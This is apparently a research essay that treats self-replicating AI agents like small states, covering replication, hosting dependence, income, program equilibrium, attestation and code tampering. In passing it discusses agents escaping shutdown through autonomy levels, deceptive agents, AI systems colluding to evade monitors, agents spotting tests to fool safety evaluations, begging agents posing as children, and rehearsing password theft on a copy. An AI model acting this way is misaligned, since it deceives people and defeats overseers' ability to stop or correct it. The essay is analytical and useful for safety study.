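If an agent could break its limit in an afternoon and use the extra power before anyone noticed, the limit would do almost nothing to reduce p2. A demilitarised zone is useful partly because troops take time to cross it. An agent would need something similar, such as hosts who release extra capacity only after a delay and tell the other parties when somebody asks for it. That seems feasible where a few known companies own the machines. It would be much harder with an agent that can run on anything it breaks into, which gives rivals a reason to fear replication through hacking more than through renting.

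An agent that accepts a limit on its strength is also less able to resist the next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press them for more. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that parties can trade power away peacefully if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. War becomes a risk when a single concession changes the odds sharply. An agent may therefore be safer giving up ten servers one at a time than making a single agreement that leaves it helpless, provided that its rival stops once it feels secure.

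The main difficulty is that the limit conflicts with the replication condition. A lineage outlasts removals by making new copies quickly, and rivals would want to limit this capacity. The twelve-copy ceiling that makes the archive agent look harmless also means it may last only 23 days when removals are frequent.

Stored copies partly solve this problem. A backup that the operators hold and only they can start makes the agent more likely to return after an accident, without giving it more power in the meantime. Rivals would have to trust the operators not to start a thousand backups at once, but the operators are people, who can at least sign contracts and answer to courts. The agent would not run continuously, but it would have a good chance of being restored, which may be enough for an archive that must be online 99 days in every 100.

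### When copies become rivals

So far a lineage has counted as a single party. Two copies are identical at the moment of copying, but they then have different experiences, and people may give them different instructions. Qu and colleagues describe each new instance as an agent that can earn, adapt and reproduce independently. They keep its top-level goal fixed in their analysis and regard systems whose goals evolve as poorly understood. They also mention Spore.fun, a project that has let agents evolve, reproduce and compete in a shared environment.

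The replication condition ignores this because it counts all copies, whatever their goals. Suppose that one copying in ten produces an agent with a different goal. At the earlier rates, copies with the original goal then replicate at 1.08 a day instead of 1.2, against removals of 1.0. Starting from ten copies, the chance that the original goal dies out rises from 16 to 46 per cent. If one copying in six changed the goal, copies with the original goal would replicate no faster than they were removed, and their extinction would be certain. The lineage as a whole could still grow, but it would then consist of agents with other goals.

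Copies can also compete without any change in their instructions. If two copies each want to keep their own instance running, their goals differ even if the wording is identical, because "own" refers to a different instance in each. When money is short, they have a conflict, and each knows the other's abilities exactly. An agent with this goal that copies itself for safety therefore creates an equally capable rival. Two copies that both want a certain archive to stay online share a goal, so when money is short they can agree that one of them should shut down, and it makes no difference which.

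The best protection against a flaw that could remove every copy at once is to make the copies differ, with different software and hosts and perhaps different underlying models. But the more they differ, the less certain it is that they will interpret the goal in the same way or keep one another's promises. A rival that has agreed a limit on computing power with one copy would then have to ask whether the agreement binds the rest.

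## Checking what the agent depends on without territory or a population

Every copy of an agent runs on a machine that somebody else owns. Estonia also depends on outsiders, for trade and defence, but no foreign company can shut the country down by closing an account. Land and people contribute to a state's security in several ways that are easy to overlook because almost every state has both. An agent has neither, so it needs a substitute for each of these contributions or has to go without.

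### What territory does

Land gives a state time to prepare for an attack. Western governments watched Russia assemble troops for months before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Someone who wants to shut down an agent's servers doesn't have to cross any land, so the closest equivalent is a notice period in the rental contract. If a host must give 30 days' notice, the archive's operators have a month to move it elsewhere. But cloud contracts commonly let the host suspend an account at once if it suspects abuse.

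A large country can also lose territory and keep fighting, as Russia did in 1812. Small states have little territory to give up, and an agent may be better off than they are in this respect. If the archive agent rents two servers from each of five unconnected hosts, losing one host leaves it with eight servers, and it needs only one to keep the archive online.

Terrain often favours the defender. Finnish troops in the Winter War used forest and snow to break up much larger Soviet columns. Encryption and careful access controls similarly protect software by making it hard for outsiders to get in. But the host already controls the machine and can turn it off without defeating those defences.

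Land also produces food, fuel and minerals, so a state that loses its foreign trade can usually still meet some of its own needs. An agent has no land and has to buy everything it uses.

Finally, a border makes an attack visible. When tanks cross it, other governments know what has happened and who did it, and those that promised to help are obliged to act. A closed account looks the same from outside whether the host found a breach of its terms, a rival paid for the closure or a card payment failed. The agent can't raise the alarm either. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, the website of a small business that an AI operator runs in public, links to a page on how anyone would know if the operator had stopped, because "a dead session can't say it's dead". An outside monitor could check the archive every few minutes and announce that it had gone down, but its checks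 would not show who was responsible or whether they had the right to take it down.

### What a population does

A government can make its citizens pay taxes and raise the rate in an emergency, but an agent's customers pay only as long as they want the service, and they are most likely to leave during an emergency.

A population can also resist, as the partisans known as the Forest Brothers did when they fought Soviet rule in the Baltic states for years after the Second World War. Even a population that doesn't fight is expensive to rule, because the occupier needs police, officials and tax collectors. Someone who captures the agent's archive needs only the passwords. An agent could hire people, and Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform that already lets agents pay humans for tasks in the physical world. But hired workers have no country to defend, and they would probably stop working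 when the pay stopped, possibly on the day of the capture.

Of these functions, only sympathy from abroad has had something like a test. iLands, a platform that appeared in July 2026, lets users create AI characters with lasting memory, internet access and limited credit. newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία* reports about 80,000 active characters. According to smartmania.cz's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*, an agent that runs out of credit pauses with its memory intact until somebody tops it up. On 9 September one of these agents, Pip, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for small paid jobs, adding that it had funds for about two and a half months. Shevlin posted the email, a stranger offered Pip a job worth 20 dollars, and soon afterwards it earned 50 dollars for a text about its own existence. (The two reports disagree on whether Shevlin or another user paid the 50.) *I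 Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a similar purchase.

These customers seem to have paid largely for the novelty. Within a week of Pip's email, Tangermann complained in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) of a bombardment of agents begging for 20 dollars to avoid being shut down, some of them pretending to be children. If each of the 80,000 agents needed one 20-dollar gift a month, strangers would have to give 1.6 million dollars monthly. By contrast, there are only about 200 states, and each has people whose suffering others can see. The archive agent might do better asking its own users, who would miss the archive, but they would probably be just as happy if somebody else ran it.

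### A tenant with several landlords

The agent is like a tenant with few protections. Courts do not treat software as a party that can hold rights, so the contract for the servers is with the agent's operators. The host can end the agent without any conquest by closing the account, and it is often entitled to do so.

A rival can exploit the agent's dependence on its host. Suppose one host supplies all ten of the archive's servers and makes a profit of 10 dollars a day on them, or 3,650 dollars a year. If the rival sends a legal complaint that would cost 5,000 dollars to answer, the host would lose less money over the next year by evicting the agent than by defending it. A rival could not remove Estonia this way, because Estonia has no host that can evict it.

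Most agents depend on the company that supplies their language model as well as on their host. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and was suspended under US export controls three days later, according to Digital Applied (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that researchers testing the model lost access after completing 218 of 240 projects. An agent that could run only on Fable 5 would also have stopped working, even if its hosting bills were paid on time.

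Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence, which differ in who can end the agent:

- Level 1: a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. The sponsor can end the agent by stopping the process or withdrawing its credentials.
- Level 2: the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still shut it down.
- Level 3: the agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume without human help. No single host can end it, so its persistence depends on the replication condition.
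- Level 4: the agent can also change its own code and methods when platforms change their rules.

The archive agent is at Level 2 if it controls its own money. Having ten copies does not put it at Level 3, because the operators rent the servers. Even a Level 4 agent still needs hosts, though it can survive losing any one of them. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, but the money in it is useful only if some host will accept it.

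Qu and colleagues present these levels as a risk to prepare for rather than a proposed design. Each higher level also takes the agent further from the control of the people entitled to stop it.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

Level 2 begins at a break-even condition, which requires expected revenue to be at least equal to operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The costs are, in order, running the language model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failed attempts. So far the archive example has counted only rent. In practice, the agent would have to pay the other costs out of its daily surplus of 20 dollars.

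The number of steps an agent can take on 20 dollars a day depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, costs 8 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 40 dollars per million of output, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If the agent reads 50,000 tokens at each step, 20 dollars pays for 50 steps, not counting the cost of its output. Muse Ember, a Meta model for repetitive tasks, costs 0.10 dollars per million input tokens according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so the same money would pay for 4,000 steps. An agent that only has to keep files online could probably manage with the cheaper model.

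The agent can also meet the break-even condition and still lose its servers, because the condition is about averages and rent is due on a particular day. If the archive's customers pay ten days late, the agent has to find 1,000 dollars for rent in the meantime, which is 50 days' surplus.

For evidence on earnings, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from Upwork. Human experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in the results they cite met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects, but scores have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Fable 5 in July 2026. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk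 overnemen?* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was at 21.3 per cent.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a mean project value of $632.60 and a median of $200. Multiplying an agent's success rate by the project price gives a rough expected income per attempt. Comparing that income with the testers' spending limit for each project gives a rough idea of whether the agent could cover its costs. The limit for Fable 5.2 in the table is an assumption carried over from Fable 5.

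| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt at the average price | Income per attempt at the median price | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 | $150 (assumed) |

At the average price, Fable 5.2 would make a profit of about 111 dollars per attempt even if it always spent up to the limit, so one attempt a day would pay for the archive's ten servers. At the median price, it would lose 67 dollars per attempt. Using the average price assumes the agent is as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, which is doubtful. Agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, and worst at projects with many interlocking files, such as architectural models. However, spending would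 usually be below the limit, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish under them.

Clients paid all of these prices to human freelancers, and the prices may not last. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that AI has hit Upwork contracts of 500 dollars or less especially hard. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, but the average income from each fell by 13 per cent. An agent that sells what a widely available model can do competes with every other agent built on that model, and with clients who can use the model themselves.

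The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. The projects come with a brief and all the files, and Scale Labs excluded any that needed direct contact with the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that tasks in this and similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, has since tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

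An agent may find it harder to get customers than to do the work. The AI operator behind Running Unattended started with 100 dollars and a target of 10,000 dollars in 60 days, and a human had to set up its accounts. It had earned nothing by the end of the second day, which is unsurprising, but it had also found another AI selling similar products that had no revenue after about 200 days. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Fable 5.2 was told to launch a business that would make at least 20,000 dollars a year. It screened 22 ideas and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, drawing on the public agendas of 201 local governments. The newsletter is impressive, but the agent still has to find people who will pay for it.

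Qu and colleagues reply to such doubts that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, or only some of the time. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week, enough to rent fewer than three of the archive's servers. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes one attempt to build the whole cycle, an agent called Automaton that must pay its own costs from a cryptocurrency wallet, stops running when the wallet is empty, and can use any profit to fund a copy of itself.

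It now seems likely that an agent could cover its costs in a narrow line of work if people brought it customers and held the accounts. There is still little evidence that an agent can do so entirely alone.

### States that have loosened their tie to land

This may overstate the importance of land and people, since some recognised parties lack one or the other. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states as the four qualifications for a state. Several governments have kept their standing after losing control of their territory, or have prepared for that loss.

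Norway's government fled to London in June 1940. It took control of about a thousand Norwegian merchant ships, whose earnings largely paid for the government in exile, so it met something like a break-even condition without any of its home territory. It also needed Britain to let it stay and other governments to keep recognising it as Norway's government. Poland's government in exile kept Britain's permission to stay but lost British and American recognition in July 1945. It remained in London until 1990, with hardly any influence on events in Poland.

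The Sovereign Order of Malta is a closer match for an agent, since it has no territory and runs medical and humanitarian services. It has diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states, although most lawyers do not consider it a state. Its headquarters are in Rome, where Italy grants its buildings a status similar to that of an embassy. The Order ruled Rhodes and then Malta for more than four centuries in all, until Napoleon took Malta in 1798. Its present standing grew out of that history, so a new charity could do the same work without gaining the same diplomatic recognition.

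Estonia's data embassy looks even more like the archive agent's arrangements. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a government data centre in Luxembourg so that the state can keep functioning if it loses its own computers or territory. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Technically, this is a backup on somebody else's property, much like the operators' stored copy of the agent. But Estonia's backup is protected by a treaty between two states, and an ordinary customer can't obtain diplomatic immunity for a server, though it can ask a host for better terms.

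Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, may lose most of its land to the sea. In 2023 it amended its constitution to declare that the state will continue permanently even if it loses its physical territory. A state can't settle that question alone, but Tuvalu's position has some outside support. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily" end its statehood. Australia has gone further in a treaty that recognises Tuvalu's continuing statehood and lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move to Australia. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other countries.

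So territory seems to matter more for becoming a state than for remaining one. That is little help to an agent, which has never been a state. The Court's wording covers states that already exist, and all of these parties have needed a host's consent, except Tuvalu, which still has its islands. They also have people. Norway had citizens under occupation, Tuvaluans would still be Tuvaluans if they moved to Brisbane, and even the Order of Malta has members.

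### No one to resist and no one to threaten

After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Estonians kept a consulate open in New York for half a century, and many of those at home still thought of the country as occupied, so there were people to restore the state when that became possible. A captured agent has no such population. Its new owner can use the servers as soon as the instructions change, and the agent can return only if someone outside, normally the operators, has a backup and wants to use it.

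But a population also gives an enemy something to threaten. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, bombers flew over Copenhagen and the government gave in within hours. The Netherlands surrendered a month later, after Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb Utrecht too. Both countries still had some means of fighting, but their governments had people to protect, so Germany could get by threats what would have taken longer to win by force.

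A rival can't put that kind of pressure on the archive agent. It can threaten to delete the servers, but they matter to the agent only because they keep the archive online. To coerce the agent, the rival would have to threaten the archive itself. It could also threaten people such as the operators or the host's staff, who might well give way even if the agent had no reason to.

Lacking territory and a population also has disadvantages for an agent. An attacker has reason to hesitate before bombing a city, because doing so kills people, causes outrage abroad and may harden resistance, but switching off ten servers has none of these effects. A rival that can't frighten an agent into a settlement also has less reason to negotiate with it, and may go straight to the host.

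## Checking what rivals can read: inspection of an agent's code

Governments know things about themselves that their rivals can only guess at, such as how long they would fight over a province and what they would accept to avoid fighting. They also have reason to bluff, so rivals discount what they claim. Fearon regards this combination as a main cause of war, alongside the commitment problem. States try to get round it with costly signals, which are actions that a state with other intentions would find too burdensome to take. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of mobilising troops in a crisis, which shows that a country will make sacrifices to get its way. But mobilising also makes the country readier to fight, so it may alarm the rival as well as inform it.

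An agent may have an easier way to convince others, because its code and instructions are files that its operators can show to anyone they choose. A rival that doubts the archive agent's goal is modest can check by reading its instructions. Whether this helps the agent depends mostly on whether it can read its rivals' files too.

### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how two parties can miss an agreement that would benefit both. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Cooperating might mean, for example, leaving the other party's servers alone. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

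Now suppose that each party submits a program to play for it, and that each program reads the other's text before choosing. One party submits a program that cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the other party submits the same program, both get 3. If either party switched to a different program, the other's program would defect and the party that switched would get at most 1, so neither has reason to switch. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the game is played only once and nobody enforces it.

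The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stability "program equilibrium" in 2004. It is a pair of programs such that neither party can do better by replacing its own program while the other party's stays the same. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The exact-copy program is fragile. If the archive's operators corrected a spelling mistake in five of the agent's ten copies, the two halves would defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

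### Cooperation between different programs

Barasz and colleagues' repair is a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. But two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, shows that they are not:

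1. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate.
2. The programs' logic can establish step 1 just by examining their code. It can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if this claim has a proof, it is true" can also prove the claim itself.
4. So a proof that both cooperate exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

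FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. A second program, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator for a payoff of 5. An agent whose code shows that it will always cooperate therefore gives a careful reader a reason to exploit it.

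These proofs put no limit on how long a program may search. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016 preprint; journal version 2019) extends the result to programs with limited resources. A C++ program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a Python version of the same program, but Critch's programs can cooperate without matching code.

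*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a different repair, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. His program cooperates at once with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program and does whatever that program does. When two of them meet, the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on, but the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, the simulating program loses little, getting 0.95 on average instead of 1. The defector gets 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

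Even short programs of this type can surprise their designers. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare a cautious rule, "defect unless you find a proof of cooperation", with a trusting one, "cooperate unless you find a proof of defection". Given enough room to search for proofs, two cautious programs cooperate and two trusting programs defect, in both cases because of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two cautious programs would do, and around 95 per cent wrongly predicted defection.

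In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved, for their own proof system, the open problem of what happens when a cautious program meets a trusting one. The cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, so with the payoffs above the cautious program gets 5 and the trusting one gets 0. A trusting agent may do well as long as agents can't read each other's code. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should adopt the cautious rule before they reveal how they work.

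A rival following the cautious rule cooperates only if it can verify that the archive agent will cooperate. If the agent's code were too tangled to analyse, the rival would defect even if the agent was certain to cooperate.

### How much do the programs need to see?

Full access to a rival's code is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs with imperfect information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. In one version, each of eight simple programs cooperates only if it calculates at least an 80 per cent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only stable outcome. At 0.48, full cooperation was also stable, and every simulated population reached it. For programs that required certainty, cooperation needed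 full transparency.

The results depend on an assumption about the length of certain proofs, and whether it holds is an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and systems that can read each other's code may more easily cover for each other. An arrangement that lets the archive agent and a rival verify a truce could also help them collude against the people responsible for them.

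### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to have programs analyse each other went badly. In a 2013 tournament where programs received their opponents' source code, the top three ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models are much better at analysing code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was a random string.

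In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing each new program, an agent saw the one its opponent had used last. Each of the ten runs had ten such stages. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff honestly, some to deceive where that helped, and some just to maximise it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Yet they did not do substantially better than their opponents, and the honest agents lost only a moderate amount to them.

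The agents' programs also came to depend less on reading the opponent's code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simple rules that reward cooperation and punish defection, which work without access to code. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that maximised their payoff did better than both other types in a simulation of long-run competition. So the fairly good result for honest agents may not extend far beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

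In a further experiment, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models much less to read. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports how the models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers asked for each decision ten times. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity but always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but not at all at 100 per cent.

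A model can justify cooperating here if it treats the similarity figure, s, as the chance that the other player will make the same choice. If it also assumes that the other player otherwise defects, as most models in the experiment did, then with the payoffs used above, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when s is above one third.

But the choice of tests behind the similarity score made little difference to how the models behaved, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores based on random noise. A rival could exploit this by inventing a high score and then defecting, so an agent that relies on such a signal needs some way to check it.

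### When only the strong side can read

Reading each other's programs protects the weak party only if the strong party has something to lose. Glass tests a game in which one player, the dictator, decides alone whether to split a sum equally or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies, drawn from nine written ones, and applied the dictator's. The strategies that did best split the sum with players who would also share and kept it all when the other player would not.

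But every strategy played both roles, so one that took too readily lost out when it was the recipient. In Glass's payoffs, receiving a share added about five times as much as giving one took away. A party that is always the dictator would receive nothing in return, so it would do best by always keeping the whole sum. The archive agent's far stronger rivals are much closer to that position.

Being readable can then be expensive. Suppose that a strong party would gain 100 from a deal, such as permission to use the archive's catalogue, and that the weak party would accept any payment of at least 20. The strong party makes a single offer. It doesn't know the weak party's minimum and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. An offer of x, up to 60, then has a probability of x/60 of succeeding and leaves the strong party with 100 − x if it does. The strong party can therefore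 expect

(100 − x)·x/60.

This is largest when x is 50, so the weak party receives 50, which is 30 more than its minimum of 20. If the strong party can read that minimum, it offers 20 and the weak party loses the extra 30.

Reading the weak party's minimum also prevents failed deals. The strong party believes there is a one in six chance that the minimum is above 50, in which case an offer of 50 fails. If it can read the minimum, it never offers too little, and the combined gain, averaged over every minimum it thinks possible, rises from 62.5 to 70. But the strong party's own average gain rises from 41.7 to 70, while the weak party's falls from 20.8 to zero. Of the 28.3 that the strong party gains by reading, 20.8 comes from the weak party and only 7.5 from avoiding failed deals.

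If a failed deal would lead to an attack, a successful deal may benefit other people, including the archive's users. The weak party gains nothing from a deal that pays only its minimum, because that is by definition the payment at which a deal is no better for it than no deal.

The weak party can sometimes reverse this. Its operators could program the agent to refuse anything below 70 and give it no way to make an exception. A strong party that read this rule would do best to offer 70 and keep 30. A government that announced such a minimum might be bluffing, but a rival can check the agent's rule.

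The rule can fail if the operators misjudge what the deal is worth to the strong party. If it is worth only 60, there will be no deal, although any payment between 20 and 60 would have left both parties better off. The strong party could also adopt a fixed rule of its own, such as never paying more than 30. A rule also gives no protection against a rival that can rewrite it.

### Rehearsing against a copy

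Armies prepare for negotiations and wars by having their own officers play the enemy, but those officers can only guess what the enemy's leaders would do. A rival with a copy of an agent can find out what it would do by testing the copy, without understanding its code. The rival makes the copy an offer, notes the answer, resets the copy so that it remembers nothing, and makes another offer. If the lowest offer the agent will accept is a whole number from 0 to 60, six test offers are enough to find it, because each answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. The real agent sees only the offer the rival makes after testing.

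A rival can rehearse deception on a copy in the same way. Suppose one message in a thousand would persuade the agent to hand over its passwords. A rival with one attempt at the real agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If it can first try 3,000 different messages on a copy, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. The real agent may still respond differently, since a language model's answers are partly random and the agent's memory may have changed. But the rival can send the same message to the copy a hundred times and see how often it succeeds.

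No state can rehearse its moves against a copy of another state's government, but a rival may be able to do this with a software agent. If the agent runs on a commercial language model, the rival can rent the same model and needs only the agent's instructions and memory to complete the copy. Even without them, it may manage a rough rehearsal. One of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents did something similar in the coin game, using a program that simulated the opponent's likely reply to each possible move before choosing one. The program had to assume that the opponent would play greedily, an assumption that a rival with a copy would not need.

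The simplest defence is to keep the important facts out of the agent. If the operators keep their minimum terms to themselves and approve each deal, a rival with a copy of the agent can learn only that it would ask them. Governments do the same when they send an ambassador to negotiate without telling the ambassador how much they would concede.

An agent could also defend itself by detecting that it is in a rehearsal and behaving differently. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter bad behaviour only if a program cannot tell a test from the real situation. An agent able to fool a rival this way could also fool its operators' safety tests, so the operators have good reason not to allow it.

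### Reading a neural network is not understanding it

The programs in the game theory above are a few lines long. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and someone who has all of them can run the model but may not be able to explain why it gives a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps one of the company's models took to produce its answers, but they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

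The gap between simple programs and large neural networks was still open in November 2026. Duclaux and colleagues call closing it a major task for future research, and expect interpretability to help by identifying features of a model that other agents could reason about. No method yet seems able to prove that an agent based on a large language model will keep a truce in every situation.

A rival can more easily read plain-language material such as the agent's instructions, its stored notes and the reasoning it writes out before acting. But readers make mistakes with these too. When Kundu and colleagues let models judge their similarity to another model from its written reasoning, the models systematically rated themselves as highly similar.

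These limits reduce the benefit of being readable more than the risk. A rival can't trust the agent with a truce without knowing how it will behave in circumstances that neither party has foreseen. But the rival needs only one number to drive a hard bargain. That number may be in the instructions, and if it isn't, rehearsal can often uncover it. An agent based on a language model may therefore reveal enough for a rival to exploit it without revealing enough for a cautious rival to trust it.

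### Proving which program is running

An agent could also show its rivals one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each party can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, the stable outcomes (leaving aside those that involve randomising) are the same as if nobody could read any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

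Attestation is meant to rule out such a switch. A security chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, a short code that changes if the software changes at all. To request proof, a rival sends a fresh random number, and the chip uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and the number together. The random number prevents the agent from replaying an old answer. The rival checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has inspected.

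A matching fingerprint is good evidence that this machine loaded that program, provided the chip reports accurately. It doesn't show that the program is harmless, and it can't reveal hidden copies. The fingerprint may also leave out the agent's memory, which can affect its behaviour as much as its code does.

Parties that distrust each other need to know whether they can trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine this problem for states that want to verify one another's use of AI chips. They expect many existing commercial designs to be too weak for this, because manufacturers plan for less determined attackers and hurry to release new chips. A designer could also deliberately build in a hidden weakness, as some people suspect the US National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. One remedy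 is to pass everything through two security chips from different blocs and lock the device if their outputs differ.

Someone also has to check the chips as they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one in every thousand finished devices very closely. Random inspection of this kind is better at revealing a large secret programme than a small one. It would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 1 per cent chance if there were ten, which is all the archive agent uses.

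The archive agent can offer attestation only if its hosts have suitable chips, and it cannot force a much stronger rival to do the same.

Even perfect attestation shows only which program an agent is running now. Patell and Guest discuss a similar difficulty with states, whose intentions can change when new people take office or existing leaders change their minds, so a signal that was honest when sent may later mislead. An agent's operators can replace its program within minutes, usually for good reasons such as fixing a security flaw. Rivals would have to keep checking, and every routine update would change the fingerprint. An agreement that ended whenever the fingerprint changed would be as fragile as the program that cooperates only with its exact copy, so the parties would need to decide in advance who inspects an update and what happens in the meantime.

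## Checking what rivals can change: modification of an agent's code

A rival can bargain harder if it can read the archive agent's instructions, but it doesn't need to bargain at all if it can edit them. It could replace "keep the archive online" with "mine cryptocurrency", and within minutes the same ten servers would be mining for the rival at the operators' expense.

States do comparable things to one another. A state can use subversion to change another's government from within. In April 1953 the CIA approved $1 million to bring down Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and a coup removed him that August. A state can also install a new government. Soviet troops occupied Estonia in June 1940, and Soviet officials chose a new cabinet. After an election open only to approved candidates, the new parliament asked to join the Soviet Union. A stronger state can also leave the government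 in place and limit what it does. After losing two wars to the Soviet Union, Finland accepted a ceiling of 34,400 men on its army in 1947, and in 1948 it promised to resist any German attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. It kept its elected parliament and its market economy.

### What a change costs

Keeping an installed government in power is expensive because troops usually have to protect it. By contrast, a rival may need only a stolen password to change an agent's goal if that goal is a line in an instruction file. Changing the underlying language model is harder, but experiments since 2025 suggest that it can take surprisingly little effort.

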